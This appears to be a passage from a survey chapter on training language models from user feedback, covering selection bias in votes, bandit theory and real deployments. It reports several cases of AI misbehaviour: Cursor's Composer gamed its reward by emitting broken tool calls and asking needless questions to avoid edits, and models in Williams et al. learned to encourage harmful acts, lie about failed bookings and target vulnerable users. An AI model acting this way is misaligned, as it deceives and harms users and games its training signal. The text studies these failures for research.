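With the best method, a log collected without randomness was almost as useful as one collected with it. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler suggest that the variety of sentences took the place of random exploration. The same phrase gets different translations in different sentences, so the log as a whole contains many of the alternatives that are missing for any single sentence. Bietti and colleagues give a similar reason for the success of their greedy learner.

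That explanation depends on the system having little to learn. It scored translations with a weighted sum of 12 features for the talks and 14 for the news, and training adjusted only those weights. The talks supplied 122,000 sentences, and nearly every verdict on them was evidence about every weight. The learner also worked with each sentence's 1,000 best translations instead of all possible ones. The experiment therefore combined a menu with a very strong form of similarity. A neural network with billions of parameters has far more ways to fit the log while getting worse elsewhere. The simulated rewards were also much more consistent than human ratings.

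### Ratings and searches on eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, repeated the attempt with a neural network and real users. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site had given about 148,000 ratings, from one to five stars, to machine translations of 69,412 English product titles. A separate log contained 164,065 translated titles that shoppers had clicked after searching in Spanish, each with the shopper's original query.

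The network they wanted to improve had never trained on product titles. They trained it using the stars as rewards and, for comparison, on the same translations with ratings assigned at random. In other runs, they trained the network to imitate the logged translations, with or without the feedback.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None on product titles | 28.38 |
| Stars as rewards, divided by the sum | 28.19 |
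| The same, with random ratings | 28.19 |
| Stars as rewards, with reward predictor | 28.41 |
| Imitating all rated translations | 34.47 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of equal size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all clicked translations | 34.39 |
| Clicked translations, with rewards for words in the query | 34.52 |

Using the star ratings as rewards worked no better than using random numbers, and selecting the five-star translations was not significantly better than selecting translations at random. The gain of about six points came from imitating the production system's translations of product titles, which required no feedback.

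The ratings were a likely cause. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' ratings (−0.05), and the annotators agreed little with one another. A reward predictor's scores correlated only weakly with new star ratings (0.12, compared with 0.88 for simulated rewards), and it greatly overrated translations with major errors. The ratings were too noisy for the experiment to show how much harm the lack of randomness did.

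The search data were more useful, but less so than a comparison with the untrained network suggests. Rewarding words that matched the query raised BLEU by only 0.13 points over imitating the same translations without the reward. The reward had a larger effect on wording, which Kreutzer and colleagues measured by how well translations matched what shoppers had typed. The untrained network scored 45.96 on this measure, imitation alone scored 63.21, and training with the reward scored 68.12.

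A query also contains more information than a rating. A shopper who types "candado" for a lock supplies a word that belongs in the translation, whether or not the system produced it. A low star rating for "cerradura", another word for a lock, would not reveal that "candado" was the right word. The successful feedback was closer to a partial correct answer than to approval of one response, so it avoided the problem of unseen alternatives without solving it.

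### An experiment on a current model

None of these studies trained a current language model on its own users' verdicts while varying how many responses were possible. A large chat service could do this by randomly assigning users to an assistant that always gives its top response or to one that samples responses and saves the probability of showing each one. The service would collect the same number of verdicts for each assistant, separately for short and long answers.

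Developers would then train copies of the model on each log, using importance weighting, a reward model and a direct method such as BCO. They would repeat each run with the verdicts shuffled among the responses, since the eBay study shows how much a model can gain from the text alone. New users, again assigned at random, would judge the resulting models. For a sample of prompts, raters would also judge 20 responses from the starting model to estimate coverage directly.

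If the number of possible responses limits learning, the advantage of training on real rather than shuffled verdicts should shrink as answers get longer, even on prompts where raters approved the same share of responses. If coverage is the limit, the advantage should depend on that share and very little on length. Comparing the two logs would show whether varied prompts can replace random display in a large neural network, as they seem to have done in a system with a dozen weights.

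The experiment would need heavy traffic. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 60% to 62%, the service would need about 9,600 verdicts on each model it compares. If users rate 0.6% of responses, as they did in Cider Chat, that means 1.6 million responses per model.

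## Whether the verdicts are a fair sample of what users think

Even a large collection of verdicts may not be a fair sample of what a service's users think. Most users give no verdict, a few give many, prompts change over time, and the assistant affects who comes back and what they ask. Real feedback therefore doesn't fit the theory's assumption of independent draws from one distribution.

### The verdicts nobody gives

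Suppose an assistant shows two responses to 10,000 users each, and each response satisfies half of them. For both responses, 5% of the dissatisfied users vote. Among the satisfied users, 1% vote on the first response and 3% vote on the second, perhaps because the second ends more warmly.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from 5,000 satisfied users | 50 | 150 |
| Thumbs-down from 5,000 dissatisfied users | 250 | 250 |
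| Recorded approval | 16.7% | 37.5% |

The second response looks more than twice as good, though users like both equally.

In general, let $v$ be the share of users whom a response satisfies, and let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the probabilities that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user vote. Recorded approval is then

$$\tilde v=\frac{g_1 v}{g_1 v+g_0(1-v)},\qquad\text{or, as odds,}\qquad \frac{\tilde v}{1-\tilde v}=\frac{g_1}{g_0}\cdot\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

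If the ratio $g_1/g_0$ is the same for every response, selective voting multiplies all the odds by the same constant and keeps the ranking the same, as Meta's resampling of hearts did. In the example, the ratio is 0.2 for the first response and 0.6 for the second, so the ranking is wrong. A model trained on such a log can raise its recorded approval by satisfying more users or by getting more of its satisfied users to vote.

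Display probabilities don't correct for this, because they describe the assistant's choice of response and not the user's decision to vote. Let $o$ be 1 if the user votes and 0 otherwise. For a fixed context, the importance-weighted estimate for a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\frac{o\,r(y)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}(\pi(x)=y)\right]=g_1 v,$$

where $g_1$ and $v$ belong to the response that $\pi$ gives. The display probability cancels and the voting probability stays. The estimate is 0.5% for the first response and 1.5% for the second. Dividing each approval by $g_1$ as well would fix it, since 50/0.01 and 150/0.03 are both 5,000. But while a language model computes $\mu$ as it writes, nobody observes $g_1$, which depends on the satisfaction of users who never voted.

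Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain why the log alone can't settle the matter. It supplies two facts, the share of responses with a thumbs-up and the share with a thumbs-down, and there are three unknowns. The first response has shares of 0.5% and 2.5%, and all of these explanations fit:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote |
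|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.56% | 25% |

Without further assumptions, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 97.5%. A log a hundred times larger would give more precise estimates of the two shares but would not narrow that range.

### Who votes

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022, provides direct evidence of the gap. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 2.8 million of its messages in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Although 31% of users voted at least once, users liked only 2.26% of messages and disliked about 2.2%, so about 51% of the votes were likes. Crowdworkers rated 83% of a sample of the messages as good.

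Some of that gap is disagreement between users and crowdworkers. Combining the vote counts with the crowdworkers' judgements shows that they considered about half of the disliked messages good and a tenth of the liked ones bad. The rest comes from selective voting. By the same calculation, users voted on roughly 6.8% of the messages that crowdworkers considered bad and 3.3% of those they considered good.

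Voting also varied with the kind of user. A classifier marked about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial, meaning more than 5% of their messages were toxic or otherwise unsafe. Users in those conversations liked 1.5% of messages, compared with 2.6% in the other conversations.

Much less is known about voters on current assistants. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though the association was weak. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but these figures may reflect recruitment through online forums and a paid survey site. Among 78 people who had never given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users or even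 those who give feedback.

The prompts that draw feedback can be unusual too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared randomly chosen prompts with prompts whose answers users praised or criticised in their next message. In one of the two chat collections it examined, the prompts that drew feedback were less specific. A model trained on the conversations with feedback therefore learns from vaguer requests than it usually gets.

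### A few users with many votes

Repeated votes from one person carry less information than the same number from different people, because a generous user tends to approve of everything and a strict one of little. If each user votes $m$ times, and any two of a user's verdicts have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ verdicts are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 10,000 votes from 500 users, 20 each with a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7 and the result is about 1,500. The margin of error on an approval rate near 50% grows from 1 percentage point to 2.5. Further votes from the same users hardly help. Even with unlimited votes, 500 users can never be worth more than 500/0.3, or about 1,670, independent verdicts.

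Splitting verdicts at random into training and test data puts the same users in both sets. A reward model that has learned which users tend to approve then scores well on the test, even if it hasn't learned which responses are good. Keeping all of a user's verdicts in the same set avoids this.

Users who vote on an unusually large share of the responses they read also pull the average towards their own tastes. Giving every user equal weight is one remedy, but it isn't obviously right. The theory defines a policy's value as the share of *responses* that users would approve, so someone who asks a hundred questions should count for more than someone who asks one.

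Some heavy voters are malicious. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's votes can change how a model behaves for everyone, whether the developer trains with KTO or DPO.

In an older experiment, Ju, Xu and colleagues tested defences against trolls (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from the labels of simulated users. With only honest users, it misclassified 4% of test messages. When half the data came from trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing individual labels that looked wrong reduced it to 19%. Removing users whose labels looked wrong too often, and then the remaining suspicious labels, reduced it to 12%, because a troll who misleads once usually does so again. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned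 to filter feedback by user for this reason.

The same filter, however, raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against trolls who submitted only unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. It also compares each user with a model trained on other data. That is reasonable for safety labels, but for approval it could remove honest people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

### Changing prompts and departing users

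A change in the mix of prompts can change which style of answer gets more approval, even if nobody's opinion changes. In an invented example, short answers satisfy 80% of people with coding questions and 40% of people with homework questions, while step-by-step answers satisfy 60% and 70%. In July, four in five prompts are about code and the rest are about homework, so short answers satisfy more people overall, 72% to 62%. In September, three in five are about homework, and step-by-step answers lead by 66% to 56%.

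The developer can correct July's log by weighting each verdict by the topic's new share of prompts divided by its old share, which is 0.5 for coding and 3 for homework. A policy that adapts its style to the topic needs no correction at all if it has seen enough homework. Neither approach helps when the right answer to a prompt has changed. An approved answer about the latest version of a program becomes wrong on the day of the next release. (Users' own standards may also change, partly in response to the assistant.)

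Morandi and Viswanathan propose watching for both problems by tracking each topic's share of traffic and testing whether approval within a topic has shifted. They haven't tried these checks on live traffic.

The approval rate can rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 500 users like chatty answers and 500 like terse ones, and users approve of 90% of responses in their preferred style and 30% of those in the other. The assistant is chatty, so each month 10% of the users who like chatty answers leave, as do 40% of those who like terse ones. After three months, about 365 of the first group and 108 of the second remain. If all users rate responses equally often, approval has risen from 60% to about 76%, even though the assistant has not changed.

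| | Approval of chatty answers | Approval of terse answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| After three months | 76% | 44% |

Approval of the chatty assistant has risen by 16 points, although its answers haven't changed, and more than half the users have left. New verdicts strongly favour chattiness, even though the original users were evenly split. This would happen even if everyone voted. It is plausible in practice, since Han and colleagues found that Meta AI users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay. A randomised test avoids this problem if the developer compares everyone originally assigned to each version, including those who left.

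The questions people ask change in the same way. If an assistant is poor at legal questions, people stop asking them, and the log then contains few verdicts that could help it improve at them.

### Cursor Composer

Training on live feedback can also let a model influence which of its failures reach the training data. That happened at Cursor, the company that trained its Tab model on accepted suggestions. Its Composer model is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on the user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions.

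Each cycle takes about five hours. Software in the editor turns users' actions into rewards, using billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. Cursor updates the model, checks it for signs of decline on coding tests, and releases it if the results are good. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that even then the signal is noisy and needs large batches, and that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of over-optimising.

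They report three changes for Composer 1.5 from a comparison of versions on live users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself, without margins of error or starting rates. None of them depends on users pressing a button, which removes much of the problem of missing votes. But if the first figure is the share of *edits* that remain, a model could raise it by attempting only easy edits.

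Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands it uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those attempts never earned a negative reward. Composer then learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

A model can learn to make broken calls even if they are discarded from training, because in the policy gradient, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, with no baseline, and the model breaks 5% of its calls. On a hard task where valid attempts succeed 20% of the time, their average reward is −0.6, and the average over all attempts is 0.95 × −0.6 = −0.57. The push on a broken call's score is the call's probability times the amount by which its reward of 0 exceeds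 that average, or 0.05 × 0.57 ≈ +0.03. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, the push is about −0.04. Broken calls therefore become more common only where the model tends to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

The second exploit arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize excessive ones, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Its Tab model had a similar safe option, showing nothing, but there Cursor had chosen the threshold at which a suggestion was worth making.

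Jackson and colleagues accept that live training offers more opportunities for such behaviour, because a model can exploit any step between the user's action and the reward, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and object when the model fails them, so each exploit becomes in effect "a bug report". A simulation also has to imitate the user, which is harder than imitating the computer.

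The argument is sound for failures that annoy people and that the developer can see. A programmer notices a broken command at once, and with a five-hour cycle the company can correct the reward quickly. But users wouldn't report an exploit they enjoyed. Even with Composer's broken calls, people had presumably been running into them all along, and the pipeline was discarding the evidence. The company noticed the problem with the questions by monitoring edit rates. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either exploit lasted, or whether a simulation would have taken longer to reveal it.

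### Modelling who votes

A developer can try to estimate the voting probabilities and correct for them. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on UltraFeedback, counting a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and simulated votes in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to vote as satisfied ones, and both groups' voting rates varied by topic. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%.

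| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average of recorded votes | 26.2% |
| Weighting by each topic's voting rate | 37.9% |
| Model with separate rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, few assumptions | 30.0% |
| The same, with assumptions about typical voting rates | 54.8% |

Weighting by topic corrects for some topics attracting more votes than others, but not for dissatisfied users voting more often within a topic. The last method came closest because it supplied the missing information about who votes. It assumed that about 7% of satisfied users vote and that dissatisfied users vote about 2.5 times as often, with room for error on both. Its 95% interval ran from 37.6% to 72.0%. The interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions with new simulated voters.

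These assumptions were unusually good. The simulator drew satisfied users' voting rates evenly from 2% to 12%, which average exactly 7%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to vote in the simulation, the method missed by 12.5 points, while simple weighting by topic missed by 0.2. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest a company can set the assumptions from its own counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, but their shortcut starts from the guess that half of users are satisfied. Their method also corrects an overall satisfaction rate, whereas training requires voting rates for each kind of response.

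### Asking a random sample

The developer can get the missing fact from a small survey that picks responses at random and asks the users who received them whether they were satisfied. If half of those surveyed liked the first response in the opening example, then about 0.5%/0.5 = 1% of satisfied users vote, compared with 2.5%/0.5 = 5% of dissatisfied users. The developer can then weight each vote in the much larger log of voluntary votes by the inverse of the rate for that group. About 1,070 replies are enough to estimate satisfaction to within three percentage points.

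People may ignore the survey too, but the resulting error is easier to limit. If 80% reply and 60% of them are satisfied, then between 48% and 68% of everyone surveyed are satisfied, depending on what the rest think. If only 40% reply and the same share of them are satisfied, the range is 24% to 84%. Microsoft's support bot already asks users whether an answer solved their problem, though the results describe only those who reply.

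Voting rates vary between responses, so one survey of the whole service isn't enough. The developer has to sample different kinds of response, and repeat the survey after each update in case the new model has changed who votes. Even so, a survey is the only remedy here that measures the selection instead of relying on assumptions about it.

### Reading follow-up messages

Many users who never press a button still react in their next message. They correct an error, repeat the request or ask for a different format. Such messages are more common than votes and contain more detail.

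*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how well two language models could revise a response with and without seeing the user's criticism of it, using 1,000 real conversations. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% with it and 26% without. An automated judge decided whether a complaint was resolved, and on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators. On artificial errors with a known correction, the agreement was good, and criticism still helped both models.

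When only the revision that used the criticism had solved the problem, a second automated judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this kind of misjudgment explains why earlier work found user feedback unhelpful. They also found that only 47.9% of the criticisms should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, someone who receives a pasta recipe and then asks for a vegan one has stated a personal need, and training on that complaint would teach the model that the original recipe was bad.

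Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on follow-ups with a method called self-distillation. The model computes the probability of each token in its earlier response twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message $u$ added to the prompt. The logarithm of the ratio serves as that token's reward:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,u,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}.$$

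If a user asks for a yes or no and the model adds an explanation, the user may complain that one word was enough. A token of the explanation might have a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.06 with it, which gives a reward of $\log 0.1\approx-2.3$. Training makes that token less likely and can leave the "yes" unchanged. If the user's next message changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and training changes little.

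One run used 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which is drawn from the public WildChat collection and favours conversations with signs of feedback. These yielded about 50,000 responses with a follow-up. A second run used 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table gives scores for the language model Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Before training | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
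| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and smaller without the selection. They don't come from copying the logged responses. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those responses, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas self-distillation raised it from 37.9 to 46.1.

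GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged responses, and the probabilities with which they produced them are unavailable. The method therefore averages over what those models said instead of what the new model would say. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the objective. They tried estimating the probabilities by training a model to imitate the log, but this made no meaningful difference. Even exact probabilities would not account for users who didn't reply. About 6,000 of the 20,000 WildFeedback conversations had no follow-up, so training excluded them. Some of those users had probably got what they needed, and others had given up. The method also cannot distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to manipulate the model.

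### Learning from edits

Users who edit a draft show what they wanted as well as what was wrong. Tucker and colleagues treat each edit as a comparison with the draft. They prove a regret bound that holds if an edit closes, on average, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap in reward between the draft and the best response, so the edited text doesn't have to be the best possible.

The proof takes two steps. The gap is at most $1/\alpha$ times the improvement that the edit makes. And since the assistant chose the draft because its scoring model ranked it at least as high as the edited text, that improvement is also the cost of the scoring model's mistake. Therefore

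$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average cost of ranking mistakes}}{\alpha}.$$

If edits close a fifth of the gap and ranking mistakes lose 0.02 on average, regret is at most 0.1. Edits that make the text worse add a further term to this bound. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses, because the user supplies a better response and the assistant doesn't have to find one by exploring.

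Tucker and colleagues simulated users with an expert language model that returned a somewhat better text than each draft. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for a model trained on comparisons between pairs of its own drafts. The result was the same when the simulated user sometimes returned a worse text, eventually in over a third of cases.

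The theorem assumes that the user provides an improved text in every round, but real users edit only the drafts they intend to use. Someone who deletes a hopeless draft and writes the email themselves leaves no edit, and someone who sends a mediocre draft unchanged looks the same as someone who found it perfect.

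## Whether approval is a fixed reward, and whether it is the right one

Better data and algorithms help a policy win more approval, but this helps users only if they approve of what is good for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users often don't, and oppose training on user approval.

They argue that, in reinforcement learning, a thumbs-up has the same effect on a model whether the response helped or fooled the user. A response can sway people's emotions and beliefs, and people usually judge it before they know its consequences and without seeing everything the assistant does. Wherever a harmful response gets more approval than a helpful one, training favours the harmful one, and a more powerful training method finds such responses more reliably. Paid annotators have similar weaknesses,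 but a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it. A real conversation may reveal the user's history and character, so a model can learn to exploit a different weakness in each kind of user.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is weak evidence that optimising for feedback was the cause, because there are few such cases and those platforms may attract more vulnerable users.

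### Wrong rewards and changing rewards

Approval can be a bad target in two ways, which require different remedies.

Suppose users ask a model for its opinion of a business plan with a serious flaw. They approve 80% of the time when it praises the plan and 50% of the time when it points out the flaw, although the criticism would save them money. If these rates stay the same regardless of what users have seen before, approval is a fixed reward and the theory's assumptions hold. But approval is a *wrong reward*, because the users' financial losses don't count towards regret, so a policy with zero regret always praises the plan.

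Suppose that praise also affects how people judge later responses. After a month of praise, they might approve of the criticism only 30% of the time. The no-carry-over assumption then fails, so the criticism has no single approval rate, and a policy's value depends on what its users saw earlier. This is a *changing reward*. The change may be for the better, as when a good tutor's students become harder to impress.

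Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of sequential decisions to cases where the AI can change a person's standards. They replace the model's single reward function with a family of functions, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ describes the person's current standards and the AI's actions can alter $\theta$. The same event can therefore earn one reward under the old standards and another under the new ones. They show that, in this setting, existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage questionable influence on people.

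A developer can look for signs that the reward is wrong by comparing verdicts with results, such as whether the business survived or what the user thinks of the advice a year later. To detect whether the reward changes, the developer has to show the same response, in the same context, to people with different histories.

### What bandit theory guarantees when rewards change

Bandit algorithms can cope with changing rewards if the changes don't depend on the responses they show. Theorists model this with an "oblivious adversary" who chooses every reward before the first round, in any pattern. The adversary need not be hostile and can represent anything outside the learner's control, such as the start of a school term. EXP3, a standard algorithm for choosing among $k$ responses without contexts, has a total regret of at most $\sqrt{7Tk\log k}$ over $T$ rounds, where regret is the shortfall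 from showing the best single response for the whole period. With three responses and a million rounds, that is about 4,800 approvals, or half a percentage point per round. The guarantee doesn't require rewards to come from a fixed distribution, but the best single response is an undemanding standard if the best response keeps changing.

An adaptive adversary also reacts to what the learner did earlier, as users do when they tire of compliments. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that the usual definition of regret then loses much of its meaning. Let $r_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)$ be the approval in round $t$ after all the responses so far. (Arora and colleagues use losses.) If the learner shows $Y_1,Y_2,\dots$, its ordinary regret is

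$$\max_y\;\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1},y)-r_t(Y_1,\dots,Y_t)\big].$$

The alternative response $y$ is judged here by users who have experienced the learner's earlier responses, even though a policy that always showed $y$ would have given them a different history. Arora and colleagues therefore define *policy regret*, which compares the learner with a policy that shows $y$ from the start:

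$$\max_y\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(y,\dots,y)\;-\;\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(Y_1,\dots,Y_t).$$

The difference matters when flattery makes users harder to please. In this invented example, approval depends on the current response and the one before it:

| Current response | After a plain response | After a flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Flattery earns 0.1 more than a plain response in both columns. An assistant that always flatters earns 0.5 per round after the first, and its ordinary regret is zero because a plain response at any of those points would have earned only 0.4. Arora and colleagues describe such a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". An assistant that was always plain would earn 0.7 per round, so the flatterer's policy regret is about 0.2 per round.

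No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. At least one of the $k$ responses, $y$, has a probability of $1/k$ or more of being the learner's first. Suppose that users who see $y$ first approve of nothing from the second round on, and that users who don't approve of everything. The learner can't foresee this or recover from it, so it loses all later approval with a probability of at least $1/k$. Its policy regret is therefore at least $(T-1)/k$, which grows in proportion to $T$. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all responses get the same approval from the second round on.

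The outlook is better if users react only to the last $m$ responses. Arora and colleagues run an ordinary bandit algorithm in batches. It picks a response, shows it $\tau$ times in a row, and learns only from the average reward over the batch. If $\tau$ is larger than $m$ and the original algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

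The first term appears because each of the $T/\tau$ decisions now counts $\tau$ times. The second covers the start of each batch, when users are still reacting to the previous response. The third covers an incomplete batch at the end. In the flattery example, batches of 35 rounds would give flattery an average of about 0.51 even if the previous batch was plain, and plain responses about 0.69 even if the previous batch was flattering, so the learner would find that plain responses are better.

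With EXP3 and a well-chosen batch length, the bound on policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. For three responses and a memory of ten rounds, the bound is about 0.31 per round after a million rounds and about 0.07 after a hundred million. Against an oblivious adversary, it is 0.005 per round after a million rounds.

For an assistant, a batch would mean keeping the same version with the same users until their reaction to the previous version had worn off. Cursor's training cycles last a few hours, which is far too short to reveal an effect that takes weeks. Nobody knows how long users' reactions to an assistant last, and some effects, such as a loss of trust, may be permanent. The theorem also applies only to a short list of responses, not to free text.

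### Experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on user approval when harmful responses can win that approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had it converse with other language models playing users. The simulated users rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on these labels with KTO. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

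The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | Learned behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | User wants encouragement to drink, gamble or do something else harmful | Encourages it | Wrong reward |
| Political questions | User's question reveals an opinion | Agrees, even with extreme views | Wrong reward |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claims success, ignores the error or talks the user out of booking | Wrong reward, with some influence on the user's later requests |
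| Advice on actions | Undecided user will enjoy a harmful activity if they try it | Leaves out the drawbacks so that the user tries it | Influence on later verdicts |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model rarely behaved this way outside the advice setting. Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

The simulated user's way of rating stays the same even in the advice setting, which comes closest to a changing reward. There, the model's first response affects what the user does, which then raises the rating of a later response. But the same rule produces that rating, applied to a conversation that now includes what the user did. Each conversation also starts with a new user, so the experiments can't show whether months of flattery change people's standards. Williams and colleagues call what they found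 "feedback gaming" and reserve the older term "feedback tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in users' values.

#### Targeting a small minority

In another therapy-talk experiment, only vulnerable users rewarded harmful encouragement. Each prompt included notes on the user's character, which suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

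A policy that maximises approval picks the response most likely to be approved in each context, so if the context reveals who is vulnerable, the size of that group doesn't affect which response its members get. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 40% of the time, while others approve of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 70% of the time. If the model can't tell them apart, encouragement gets more approval only when more than about 55% of users are vulnerable. If it can, encouraging the vulnerable users gets more approval however few they are. With 2% vulnerable, encouraging only them raises overall approval to 70.4%, from 69.4% when everyone gets honest advice, and a developer might welcome that change.

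The model could learn to target vulnerable users without notes about their character. Williams and colleagues removed these notes in some follow-up tests, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. When the opening messages contained only faint clues, the model struggled to tell the two groups apart in one turn but had no difficulty in two turns. When the openings were identical, the model had to work out the difference from the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. In another test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than when the notes described them as gullible.

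#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the examples. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. Even without safety data, training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's.

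Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful responses before each round of training. The four versions of this filter they tried often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, which is harder to detect. Selecting the highest-rated conversations after filtering favours whatever wins the most approval without triggering the filter, so the model may learn harmful behaviour that the filter misses.

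#### What simulated users can't show

The experiments show what training on this kind of approval does, but not how common such approval is. Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward harmful responses. The booking tool always failed, and harmful activities always led to a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that a few real users behaving this way would be enough, because training can lead a model to target them.

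The labelling method may have made it easier to target vulnerable users. If their conversations all had the highest ratings, these 2% of users could supply 32% of the thumbs-up examples, because only one in sixteen conversations receives a thumbs-up. On a real service, they would have that much influence only if they voted far more often than other users. With fewer votes, the same behaviour might take longer to emerge or disappear among the other changes during training.

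Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. This result supports the claim that people reward deception by mistake, though the stakes were lower and the annotators were not the model's own users.

### The GPT-4o update

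On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. By 27 April the company considered the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

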